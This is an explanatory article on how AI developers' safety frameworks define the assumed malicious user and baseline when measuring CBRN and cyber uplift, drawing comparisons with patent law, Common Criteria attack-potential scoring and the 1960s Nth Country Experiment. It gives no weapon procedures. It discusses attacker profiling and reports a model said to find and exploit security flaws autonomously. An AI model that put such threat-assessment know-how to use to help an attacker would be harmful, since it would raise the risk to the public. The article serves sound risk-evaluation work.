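# Skill levels of the assumed malicious user in AI security and weapons risk assessment

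## What is the assumed user in a risk assessment, and why is one needed?

Before release, AI developers test how much their most capable models could help someone planning serious harm, especially with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or cyberattacks. The answer depends on what that person can already do, so a risk assessment needs an *assumed user*, an imagined malicious individual or group whose abilities are its starting point. In some assessments this user has no training, while in others it is a science graduate or a team of specialists. The same model can pass under one assumption and fail under another.

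A risk assessment needs an assumed user because the same answer from a model can be dangerous in one person's hands and harmless in another's. For example, someone might ask why a laboratory procedure keeps failing and get a page of correct technical advice. An adult who has had no science since school couldn't use the advice, and a specialist would already know it, but a biology graduate stuck at exactly that step could act on it the same afternoon. An assessor would call the answer dangerous only with the graduate in mind.

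Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights used similar reasoning to choose participants for a large trial. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, excluded people with no technical education, who could not turn a model's instructions into action, and people of medium or high skill, who could plan an attack without the model. This reasoning somewhat understates what skilled people could gain. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, though no new basic competence. They also suggest, without having measured it, that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can judge the reply.

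### Frameworks and thresholds

The choice of user matters in practice because companies have tied release decisions to it in their *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that set out how a developer will handle the most severe risks of its models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen companies that promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four that joined later, and twelve that had published one by December 2025. The frameworks make what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls "if-then" commitments, which require stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model that reaches the level "High" needs safeguards against misuse before release.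 A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well, and development must halt until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would suffice.

The "if" in such a commitment is a *threshold*, the level of capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or further review. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes these capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself, and notes that developers can use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Almost everything below concerns capability thresholds. Their wording changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its framework.

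### Uplift and the baseline

*Uplift* is what the assumed user can do with the AI model beyond what the same user could do without it. As a subtraction:

uplift = (result for the user with the baseline and the model) − (result for the same user with the baseline alone)

The *baseline* is the set of tools that the user is assumed to have without the model, such as today's internet or the tools of a fixed past year. Uplift is the difference between what the user can do with the model and the baseline tools and what the same user can do with the baseline tools alone. If a developer specifies neither the user nor the baseline, no one can check the claim that a model "gives little uplift". Some invented figures show how much the measured uplift can vary with these two choices. Suppose that examiners mark a task out of 100.

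| Assumed user | Baseline | Score without the model | Score with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no science | Search engine | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Biology graduate | Search engine | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Biology graduate | Search engine and last year's AI models | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Specialist | Search engine | 90 | 92 | 2 |

The graduate reaches 55 with the model in both rows. The uplift falls from 25 to 5 only because the tools used for comparison differ. A low uplift also does not always mean low danger. Chan and colleagues point out that states and groups with similar resources may gain little in relative terms, but even a modest gain could matter more where specialists and advanced laboratories are already in place.

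Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a threshold as the point where a model would make "an actor" much better able to do severe harm than "existing tools" already allow. This definition also leaves whoever applies it to decide which actor and which tools to consider.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early OpenAI study from 2024, used the internet as its baseline and recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, so readers could tell which users each result applied to. OpenAI's assessment of its model o1-preview later that year was harder to interpret. According to the blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI found the model significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, and raised its CBRN risk rating from "low" to "medium". The post points out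 that this finding does not show whether a novice would have benefited too.

The subtraction also depends on which result is measured. Most studies have examiners grade answers or written plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases in which an AI system raises an untrained person's practical skill enough for them to perform a complex technical task competently. A model might greatly improve what someone can write but barely improve their laboratory work, so an uplift figure should be reported with the task used to measure it.

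Baselines can be fixed or moving. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include the largest American developers, sets out the case for each. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, gives a consistent point of comparison. But it may handicap a careful company whose rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline compares each model with whatever is already available. The Forum worries that this can lead to "risk creep". If a framework reacts to a gain of five points, and ten successive models each add two points over the one before, none of them crosses the threshold, yet the user ends up twenty points better off. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly objects that comparing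 models with earlier AI systems, when a human or non-AI baseline was possible, can gradually make intolerable risks look normal.

Developers use different baselines. According to the Frontier Model Forum in June 2025, Anthropic's initial assessments used a fixed baseline of 2023, while Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download). Meta asked whether a model made possible something that no existing tool, including other companies' frontier models, could already do. OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. Its threshold for novices is set against the tools available in 2021, but its rules on safeguards allow some adjustment if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protection. A fixed baseline measures what AI as a whole has added since the chosen year, while a moving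 one measures what a single release adds, so uplift figures with different baselines should not be ranked together.

A threshold also has to specify what the help is for. A *known threat* is a weapon of a kind that already exists, and a *novel threat* is one that would have to be newly designed. Frameworks tend to match known threats with less skilled users and novel threats with experts. For known threats, the concern is how many people could carry out an attack. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy warned that significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage. For novel threats, the concern is severity, because society may have few defences ready against a new weapon. When OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it expected its coming models to reach the High level, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons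 risk are imminent* (2025) explained that the company was talking about "novice uplift" and not necessarily about new types of weapon. This convention has exceptions. Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, has a lower risk level for a model that helps an existing expert with a known threat.

### What an assumed user can have

"Novice" and "expert" describe a person's training, but whether someone can act on advice depends on more than training. Assumed users can differ in schooling, hands-on skill, money, time, equipment, helpers and practice with AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, groups these into six scales, combining schooling and hands-on skill.

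| Attribute | Lowest level in Zhang's scheme | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling and hands-on skill | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery of the field |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | Six months or more |
| Equipment | What anyone can buy or download | Large facilities that run continuously |
| Helpers | One person, or two to four doing everything | An institution of a hundred or more |
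| Practice with AI | Typing requests into an existing product | Extending what experts thought possible |

The scales are separate because the same group can rate high on one attribute and low on another. Zhang's example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money and poor equipment, but with good knowledge of the field and plenty of time. A single label such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" would misdescribe such a group.

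Frameworks that name a user usually specify only one or two of these attributes. In April 2026, Zhang collected every description of a malicious user from the twelve published frameworks. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave none, and several others gave only a level of education or a word like "expert". Magic, a developer of coding models, gave one of the fullest descriptions: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. It doesn't specify whether the student has helpers or experience with AI.

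When a risk assessment leaves details about the user unspecified, the evaluator has to fill them in, knowingly or not. A biology graduate with a free weekend and one with six months and full access to a university laboratory both satisfy "undergraduate degree in science", but a trial of one would reveal little about the other. Even automated tests make implicit assumptions about the user. An evaluator may count a model as successful if it gets a task right once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and which of these is realistic depends on how much time and money the user has for repeated tries. Two laboratories can therefore report figures for what looks like the same risk while assuming different users. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* adds that thresholds often don't specify even whether the user is a novice or an expert, and that companies may underestimate risk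 if they test without taking expert attackers into account.

Zhang accepts that companies will assume different attackers, and one might argue that they should be free to, since they face different dangers. Zhang proposes only that each company state its choice on every line before it runs its tests, much as medical researchers register their plan of analysis before a trial. This seems right. It would make disagreements about the user visible, though it would not settle which user companies should worry about.

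### Three ways to write a threshold

Some thresholds specify the user's skill level, for example that a novice could do a certain thing with the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry has this form. It is easy to understand because it describes who would become dangerous, but testing it directly requires novices, who are slow and expensive to recruit, so developers often use substitutes. In October 2026, OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), one piece of evidence was a test of the model's own knowledge, on which it scored 85% after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI treats 80% as indicative of High capability. What a novice could achieve has to be inferred from that score, and OpenAI cautioned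 that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

Other thresholds specify the level of help the model gives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Amazon's, which requires "expert-level, interactive instruction" that also gives material uplift to someone who is not an expert in the subject. Specialists can judge the level of instruction by reading a conversation, but this doesn't show them what the user can then do. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine, and 67 specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. The model gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, in 19% to 69% of conversations depending on the domain. The researchers found material uplift, defined as a statistically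 significant gain of more than a tenth of the scoring range, only in the radiological domain. After Amazon added safeguards, a repeat of the test found no domain above the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are specialists' estimates of what would have worked. Still, the gap between the two measures is wide enough to show that expert-level instruction is not sufficient evidence of material uplift.

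A threshold can also describe what the system does alone. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity does not mention a novice or expert user. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had crossed this threshold. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Somebody still has to supply the goal, the tools and the access, so the user's money and equipment still matter, though their schooling largely does not.

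Risk ratings can't be compared directly when their thresholds are defined differently. Infobae reports that OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. The High rating is based on what a novice could do with the model's help, while the Critical rating is based on what the model could do with hardly any human help. The difference in ratings therefore doesn't mean that the model is one step more dangerous in cybersecurity than in biology.

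## How did patent law, security certification and nuclear policy define a skilled person?

Long before AI developers needed an assumed user, other institutions had to describe an imaginary person's abilities and use that description to decide real cases. Patent examiners ask what a competent worker in a trade would have thought of. Laboratories that certify security products ask how capable an attacker must be to break them. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked what a few young physicists could work out without access to secrets. AI risk assessment resembles these practices in structure, but AI developers did not necessarily borrow from them.

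### The person having ordinary skill in the art

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Under American law, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious to a *person having ordinary skill in the art*, where "art" means the technical field. Under the United States Patent and Trademark Office's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), examiners presume that this fictional person knew the relevant art at the relevant time, which for current applications is just before the filing date. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines* have a similar definition for international applications.

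In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that deciding whether an invention is obvious requires settling three factual questions: what the field already knew, how the invention differs from it, and the level of ordinary skill in the field. The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, listed five factors that help determine that level in *In re GPAC Inc.* (1995): the problems that come up in the field, earlier solutions to them, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the education of the people who work there. Some factors may be absent in a given case, and one may outweigh the rest.

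One dispute in the GPAC case was whether schooling or practice makes a person skilled. GPAC owned a patent on a system for removing asbestos from buildings without letting the dust escape. Its experts testified that ordinary workers in the trade had hands-on experience and little formal engineering education. A low skill level would have helped GPAC, because a less skilled worker would find fewer inventions obvious. The court accepted the testimony as relevant but gave more weight to the work's danger and heavy regulation, which it thought demanded technical sophistication and professional skill.

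The court also assumed that this worker had read very widely. It counted patents on ventilation flaps for camping tents against GPAC because they dealt with the same sealing problem, though few asbestos contractors are likely to have read them. Patent law's skilled person therefore has an ordinary worker's skill but knows the literature better than any ordinary worker does, and is more like a contractor with an excellent search tool than a contractor alone.

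No formula combines these factors into a skill level. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, counted six factors and complained that the Federal Circuit had given "remarkably little guidance" on their use. A panel of the USPTO's appeal board defended this flexible approach, arguing that evidence about skill varies widely from case to case. But it also called a finding on skill level an important guarantee of objectivity, since without one examiners could ask only whether an invention seems obvious to them.

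According to *Setting the Level of Skill May be Critical in Niche Arts*, on the law blog Patents Post-Grant, challengers of a patent often argue for a higher level of skill and owners for a lower one, but the dispute rarely changes the result when the technology is predictable and the field is not highly specialised. It did change the result in *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007), a case about antibiotic ear drops. The trial court took the ordinary practitioner to be a family doctor or paediatrician and upheld the patent. The Federal Circuit decided it should be a specialist in ear treatments or a developer of such drugs, and found the invention obvious. The treatise chapter *Graham Factor (3)* uses the case to show that an inventor's own qualifications can matter when a court sets the level of skill, even though the inventor is not the standard and may be far more skilled than others in the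 field.

Courts must also decide how resourceful the skilled person is. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor that sends the pedal's position to the engine. According to the Congressional Research Service, Teleflex sued KSR in 2002, and KSR argued that any ordinary pedal designer would have found the combination obvious. The trial court agreed with KSR, but the Federal Circuit did not. The Supreme Court said the Federal Circuit had wrongly assumed that a person of ordinary skill would turn only to earlier devices designed for the same problem. It instead described "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

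That sentence did not change anyone's education or experience, but the legal blog Patently-O's *KSR v Teleflex* (2007) expected the decision to make patents easier to invalidate and to lower their average value in the short term. AI evaluators similarly have to choose what kind of user to assume when a model's answer leaves a gap. A user who only follows instructions stops there, while one with ordinary creativity may fill the gap. A label such as "undergraduate degree in science" does not specify which user to assume.

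### Could that person follow the instructions?

Patent law uses the same fictional person to test *enablement*, the requirement that an application describe the invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make and use it. Some trial and error is acceptable, but the description fails if the skilled reader would need "undue experimentation". The Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988) set out eight factors for judging this. One is the level of ordinary skill in the field, and the others are the breadth of what the inventor claims, the nature of the invention, what the field already knows, how predictable the field is, how much direction the inventor gives, whether there are working examples, and how much experimentation is needed.

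The USPTO examiners' manual covers this test in a chapter, *The Enablement Requirement* (2013), which has since been revised. The chapter requires less guidance from an inventor when more is already known in the field. A patent need not teach what skilled readers already know, and preferably leaves it out. A new technology needs much fuller instruction, because even a skilled reader knows little about it. As knowledge in a field grows, a description that would have failed if filed in January 1990 might pass if filed in January 1996. In the terms of AI assessment, patent law sets the baseline separately for each application, as of its filing date.

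Whether experimentation is "undue" also depends on the resources that the skilled person is assumed to have. In one case that the USPTO cites, studies costing about $50,000 and taking six to twelve months were not enough, on their own, to make the experimentation undue. If an invention draws on two fields, the description may assume a specialist in each. An appeal board accepted a description that a computer specialist could carry out in cooperation with a fuel injection specialist. A description can therefore meet the legal standard even if one person working alone with little time might fail to carry it out.

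High skill in a field can help make a patent's description sufficient, but it does not guarantee it. In *Wands*, the invention was a laboratory test that relied on antibodies, and the court found the description sufficient because it gave considerable direction, the methods were well known, and skill in the field was high. The Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned antibodies that help to lower cholesterol. Amgen had identified 26 by their exact structure but claimed every antibody that performed the same two functions, potentially millions. It argued that scientists could find the rest by following its "roadmap" or by altering known antibodies and testing the results. The Court unanimously rejected this argument because the methods amounted to "little more than two research assignments".

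The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) keep the *Wands* factors in use for all technologies after *Amgen* and report a similar decision on a patent that disclosed only eleven antibodies. The distinction between instruction and a research assignment is useful for AI too. A model that tells an expert to generate candidates and test them until one works has only described what the expert already does. How much the advice helps depends on how much of the search it removes, which a grader who checks only whether the advice is correct would miss.

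### What rising skill does to both tests

The pedal from *KSR* shows how the same change in the assumed person affects the two tests. Suppose someone writes a one-page note explaining that a standard electronic sensor should be fitted to the fixed pivot of an adjustable pedal. A pedal designer of ordinary skill would not have needed the note, because the Supreme Court found this step "well within the grasp" of such a person, according to the part of the opinion reproduced on Notre Dame's page *Talk:KSR International Co. v. Teleflex, Inc*. The other judgements in the table are invented.

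| Assumed reader | Would think of it unaided? | Could build it from the note? | What the note adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with no training | No | No | Nothing usable |
| Car mechanic | No | Yes | A working pedal |
| Pedal designer | Yes | Yes | Perhaps some time saved |

In patent law, assuming a higher level of skill makes more inventions obvious and more disclosures sufficient. For example, a description that is insufficient for a driver can be sufficient for a mechanic, and an invention that is not obvious to a mechanic can be obvious to a designer. This stops patent owners from arguing for the least able worker imaginable, because that worker would find nothing obvious but could not follow the patent either.

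Applied to AI, the rule is that a more skilled assumed user needs less help to succeed and gains less from it. Gains fall with skill only among users who can act on the help, which the driver cannot. A valid patent has to be written for a reader in the middle range of skill, like the mechanic, because the invention must not be obvious to that reader and the text must enable them to make it. Gupta and colleagues chose their participants from the same range.

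The comparison fails because patent law and AI frameworks differ in who chooses the person. Patent law has one person of ordinary skill for each field, and the skills of people who work in the field are evidence of what that person can do. The patent owner and the challenger have opposing interests in how skilled that person is, and a court decides between them. AI frameworks assume several users, often a novice for known threats and an expert for novel ones, and no arbiter can rule that a company has picked the wrong one. In the pedal example, a developer could assume either the driver or the designer and report little uplift in both cases, and nobody would have a standing right to argue for the mechanic.

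Patent law uses the typical worker as its standard because it would be unfair to judge an invention by what a genius might have thought of. A risk assessor has less reason to focus on the typical case, because if most people who would misuse a model are incompetent, the few competent ones may account for most of the danger.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Security certifiers can't rely on one typical attacker either, because a product that keeps out a curious teenager may not keep out a well-equipped criminal group. Under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and firewalls, evaluators score the attack by adding points for five factors. The total measures *attack potential*, the term in the companion manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, for the effort that an attack demands. These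 are the main values in the manual's 2017 edition, version 3.1; the 2022 edition keeps the five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
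| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Security certification gives each level of expertise a fixed meaning. A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient attacker is familiar with how this type of product behaves, and an expert also understands the underlying algorithms, hardware and methods of attack. "Multiple experts" means that different steps of an attack need expert knowledge of different fields. Several proficient people working together still count only as proficient. Knowledge of the target is separate from expertise, since an expert engineer may never have seen the product's internal design documents.

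For example, an attack that needs a month (4 points), a proficient attacker (3), restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 15 points. An attack that scores under 10 needs only "basic" potential, while one that scores 10 to 13 needs "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". The example therefore needs an attacker with moderate potential. If it is the easiest attack the evaluators can find, they can certify the product as resistant to enhanced-basic attackers but not to moderate ones.

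Because the points are added, more skill can offset less time in the total. With the other three factors unchanged, a layman with two months, a proficient attacker with one month and an expert with one week all score 15. The evaluator must first judge that a layman could complete the attack at all, and the points then rate how demanding it is. The score therefore does not mean that any layman could break the product in two months. The equivalence between skill and time is also a convention. Nobody has shown that the difference between proficient and expert equals exactly three weeks of an attacker's time.

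Even so, the table has an advantage over a label such as "novice", because evaluators who disagree have to say which line they disagree on. They could also use it to describe uplift roughly. If an AI model let the proficient attacker in the example finish in a week instead of a month, the total would fall from 15 to 12 and the attack would move from moderate to enhanced-basic, lowering the unchanged product's resistance by one level. Improvements too small to change the score on any line would not show up.

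Smart card certifiers use a refined version in which they score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition. An expert may need months to discover an attack, after which someone much less skilled can repeat it by following the written procedure. Assuming a single user hides this division of labour. The division matters for AI because a model could help with discovery, repetition or both, and different people would benefit in each case.

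The Common Criteria rate what an attack requires, whereas the research organisation RAND uses operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5) to rate attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states. Most AI frameworks also start with the attacker. Either approach can work, but an assessor who starts with a named attacker still has to establish what the attack requires before deciding whether that attacker could carry it out.

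### The Nth Country Experiment

Patent examiners and security evaluators reason about a hypothetical person, but in 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used real people as the assumed user. Its Nth Country Experiment tested whether a small number of trained people, without any classified information, could produce a credible nuclear weapon design. The "Nth country" was whichever state acquired nuclear weapons next. Four states had tested one when the experiment began, and China became the fifth that October.

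The assumed user was a small country with a few capable physicists. The laboratory chose young physicists to represent it who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with nuclear weapons. Three took part, one of them replacing another who left early. They worked from published literature. To learn how an experiment would turn out, they described it in writing, and experienced laboratory staff sent back an estimated result.

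The work ended in 1967 after about three person-years. The task was to produce a design on paper, so nobody built anything. The government later released the official summary with large parts blacked out. The remaining text indicates that the laboratory's weapons designers judged the design credible, so the official answer to the question appears to have been yes.

That answer applies to a very particular kind of user. The participants were beginners in weapons design but highly trained in physics, so a framework could call them novices or experts depending on which field it treats as relevant. They had salaries and years to work. A leading weapons laboratory had selected them, and three people are too few to show how often other new physicists would succeed. The staff's estimates also gave them information that an isolated country would have had to get by running its own tests, with the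 expense and mistakes that involves.

The experiment measured what the assumed user could do with only the baseline, which was the public literature of the mid-1960s. It had no comparison group because it was not a study of uplift. If the assumed user can already do the task with the baseline, an AI model can add speed or reliability but not the ability itself, and a test limited to that task will show little uplift however capable the model is.

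The result was also limited because the experiment did not include obtaining the material, manufacturing the device or testing it. If the Livermore laboratory's judgement was right, secrecy about design was a weak barrier against a state with trained physicists, and most of the remaining difficulty lay in those steps.

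## How do AI developers define the novice who might seek a chemical or biological weapon?

Livermore's physicists had doctorates but had never worked on weapons. AI companies would disagree about whether a biologist with a doctorate but no weapons experience is a novice. Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons covers help to "a non-subject matter expert", which could include this biologist. Anthropic's covers help to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", and a doctorate is well beyond that.

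### The current definitions

Anthropic's wording comes from the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons in the July 2026 version of its policy. OpenAI's comes from its April 2025 framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was redrafting it, so its definition of a novice may change. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy that previously had another title. Amazon's framework is older, but the company was still applying it in January, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). The table gives only what each company's threshold specifies.

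| Developer | Schooling or skill | Resources | Time | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate STEM degree | An individual or a group, with no budget given | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI | "Novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Not specified | Not specified | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
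| Amazon | Not an expert in the subject | Not specified | Not specified | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Low to medium | Not specified | No generative AI |
| Meta | Low or moderate skill | A small cell | Not specified | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

None of these five companies specifies how long the novice has. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, describes a less capable novice, who has less than undergraduate knowledge and works with home facilities. The thresholds in the table do not specify where the novice works, so an evaluator could assume either a kitchen or a university laboratory.

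Amazon describes the user more precisely in its cyber threshold, which assumes a moderately skilled person, for example someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. Its CBRN threshold gives no level of education, so it covers everyone from a school leaver to a professor of economics. This person must be able to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, so a model that helped someone succeed only once in many attempts would not meet the threshold.

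Meta describes the model's capabilities in more detail than the user's knowledge. Its examples of those capabilities include doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts. Meta also links low and moderate skill with medium-impact weapons, and high skill with high-impact ones. A model that enabled unskilled people to obtain a high-impact weapon would not exactly fit either description, though Meta would presumably not treat it as safe.

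### How the definitions changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was more specific about schooling than the current version is. A model reached the High level if it could enable anyone with basic training in a CBRN-related field (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. One way to reach the Critical level was to enable anyone to create a known CBRN threat without further training. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had published this first version well before any model approached such capabilities.

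The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety reprints the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025, including OpenAI's 2025 wording. OpenAI had replaced the biology course with "a basic relevant technical background" and given no example. It had also removed the untrained user from the Critical level, which now covers experts who develop novel threats and systems that complete the work without human intervention. A model that could guide a complete beginner would therefore still be rated High, the same as one that could guide only people with some scientific background, whereas the 2023 scale would have given the two models different ratings.

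Anthropic's definition lost detail too. In October 2024, Anthropic assumed attackers who had funding and up to a year, "but no initial specialized expertise". It compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with 2023's online resources. The word "initial" matters because a science graduate with a year and some money could take courses and practise, and might no longer be a novice by the end. The July 2026 threshold leaves out the attackers' funding and time, and the baseline for comparison. Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy that February. Anthropic also narrowed the weapons covered from all CBRN weapons to chemical and biological ones "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".

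The change makes the threshold harder to test consistently. A test that gave participants a weekend would not have matched the user described in the 2024 policy, but the 2026 wording allows either a weekend or a year. Evaluators will usually measure less uplift on a long task if they choose the shorter test.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, widened its definition of the assumed user. In early 2025, its threshold covered models that could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor". By September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had extended this to "low to medium resourced actors". In April 2026, the company kept the same users but added a lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

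Meta seems to have changed its baseline. In 2025 it counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools, but its new framework considers an outcome only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". An outcome that a rival's model already makes possible can therefore still be considered. Meta uses this rule to choose which outcomes to worry about, and does not present it as the comparison group for a trial.

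### Who counts as a novice?

The answers below apply these definitions to particular people. They are interpretations of the companies' wording, and no company has ruled on these cases.

| Person | Anthropic | OpenAI | Amazon | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer with no biology since school and ordinary savings | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology graduate with ordinary savings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
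| Biologist with a doctorate and almost no money | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Rich investor with no science | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the biology graduate is clearly a novice under all five definitions. No company's wording clearly includes both the investor and the poor biologist, who are opposites. Several companies have separate thresholds for experts, so a "No" does not mean that a company ignores the person.

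Whether the software engineer counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition depends on the word "relevant". If it means relevant to biological or chemical weapons, the engineer, like the investor, has too little relevant training to count. If any technical training is relevant, because it teaches people to follow complicated instructions and find out why something failed, the engineer is included. The 2023 example of a biology course favoured the narrower reading, but OpenAI has dropped that example. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticised the High threshold for biology and chemistry as unclear about which capability it concerns. There is little doubt that the engineer fits Anthropic's definition, since a degree in software engineering is an undergraduate STEM degree.

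The effect of including the engineer depends on how many novices a model must be able to help. If one successful novice is enough, a wider definition can only make the threshold easier to cross, because it adds people who might succeed. But if the model must be able to help every novice, or a typical one, including the engineer makes the threshold harder to cross, because the model has to make up for the biology the engineer never learned. OpenAI's phrase "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" allows both readings. The first reflects the risk better, because a model that enabled only one graduate in a thousand to build a weapon would still be dangerous.

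Google DeepMind's threshold raises a different problem because it is based on resources, not schooling. Read literally, the threshold covers an unemployed microbiologist as a low-resourced actor. But "resources" can also include people. Anthropic's example of a "well-resourced team", in its threshold for novel weapons, has both millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. If Google DeepMind uses the word in this wider sense, a low-resourced actor would lack trained staff as well as money, and the microbiologist would be harder to classify.

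A study with school leavers and a study with unemployed scientists could both claim to test low-resourced users, but the choice of participants would affect the results. The school leavers might fail at the first step that needs laboratory experience, while the scientists might need the model only for the few steps outside their own speciality. Researchers couldn't use either result in place of the other, and an average of the two wouldn't describe either group.

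Google DeepMind also uses its assumed user to decide how well to protect a model from theft. It reasons that the actors likely to gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to be as capable of stealing it as a group at OC3, the middle level of RAND's scale of cyber attackers. This reasoning holds if actors with low resources also have weak hacking skills. It is less convincing if a small group has little money but one very good hacker, or if a more capable group steals the model and passes it on.

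### What the companies agree on

The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies use a version of a threshold based on whether a model significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Its brief draws on discussions among member companies and with outside specialists. On users, it reports full consensus only that developers should measure uplift for low-skilled people. Some companies also want to measure uplift for highly skilled people, but there was not yet consensus on this.

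The companies agree that novices matter, but their definitions cover different people. The Forum lists people with no science background, a general STEM background or an advanced biology degree as separate kinds of user who may need different levels of help. "Limited scientific expertise" could describe the first two groups. The consensus also comes from an industry body with American member companies, so it is little evidence of the views of developers elsewhere, such as those in China.

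The Frontier Model Forum adds that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because a novice also needs facilities and materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. On this view, crossing the threshold does not show that an attack has become likely, so an imprecise definition is more tolerable. However, a model that wrongly falls below the threshold may never be assessed further.

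### The choice of baseline year

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between OpenAI's baseline of 2021 and Anthropic's former baseline of 2023. The "online resources" of 2023 could therefore include several public chatbots of a kind not available in 2021, though Anthropic's 2024 policy did not specify whether they did. Anthropic's present policy uses 2023 again in its threshold for novel weapons, which refers to a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". An assessment with that baseline leaves out whatever the first chatbots contributed, while one with OpenAI's baseline counts it as uplift.

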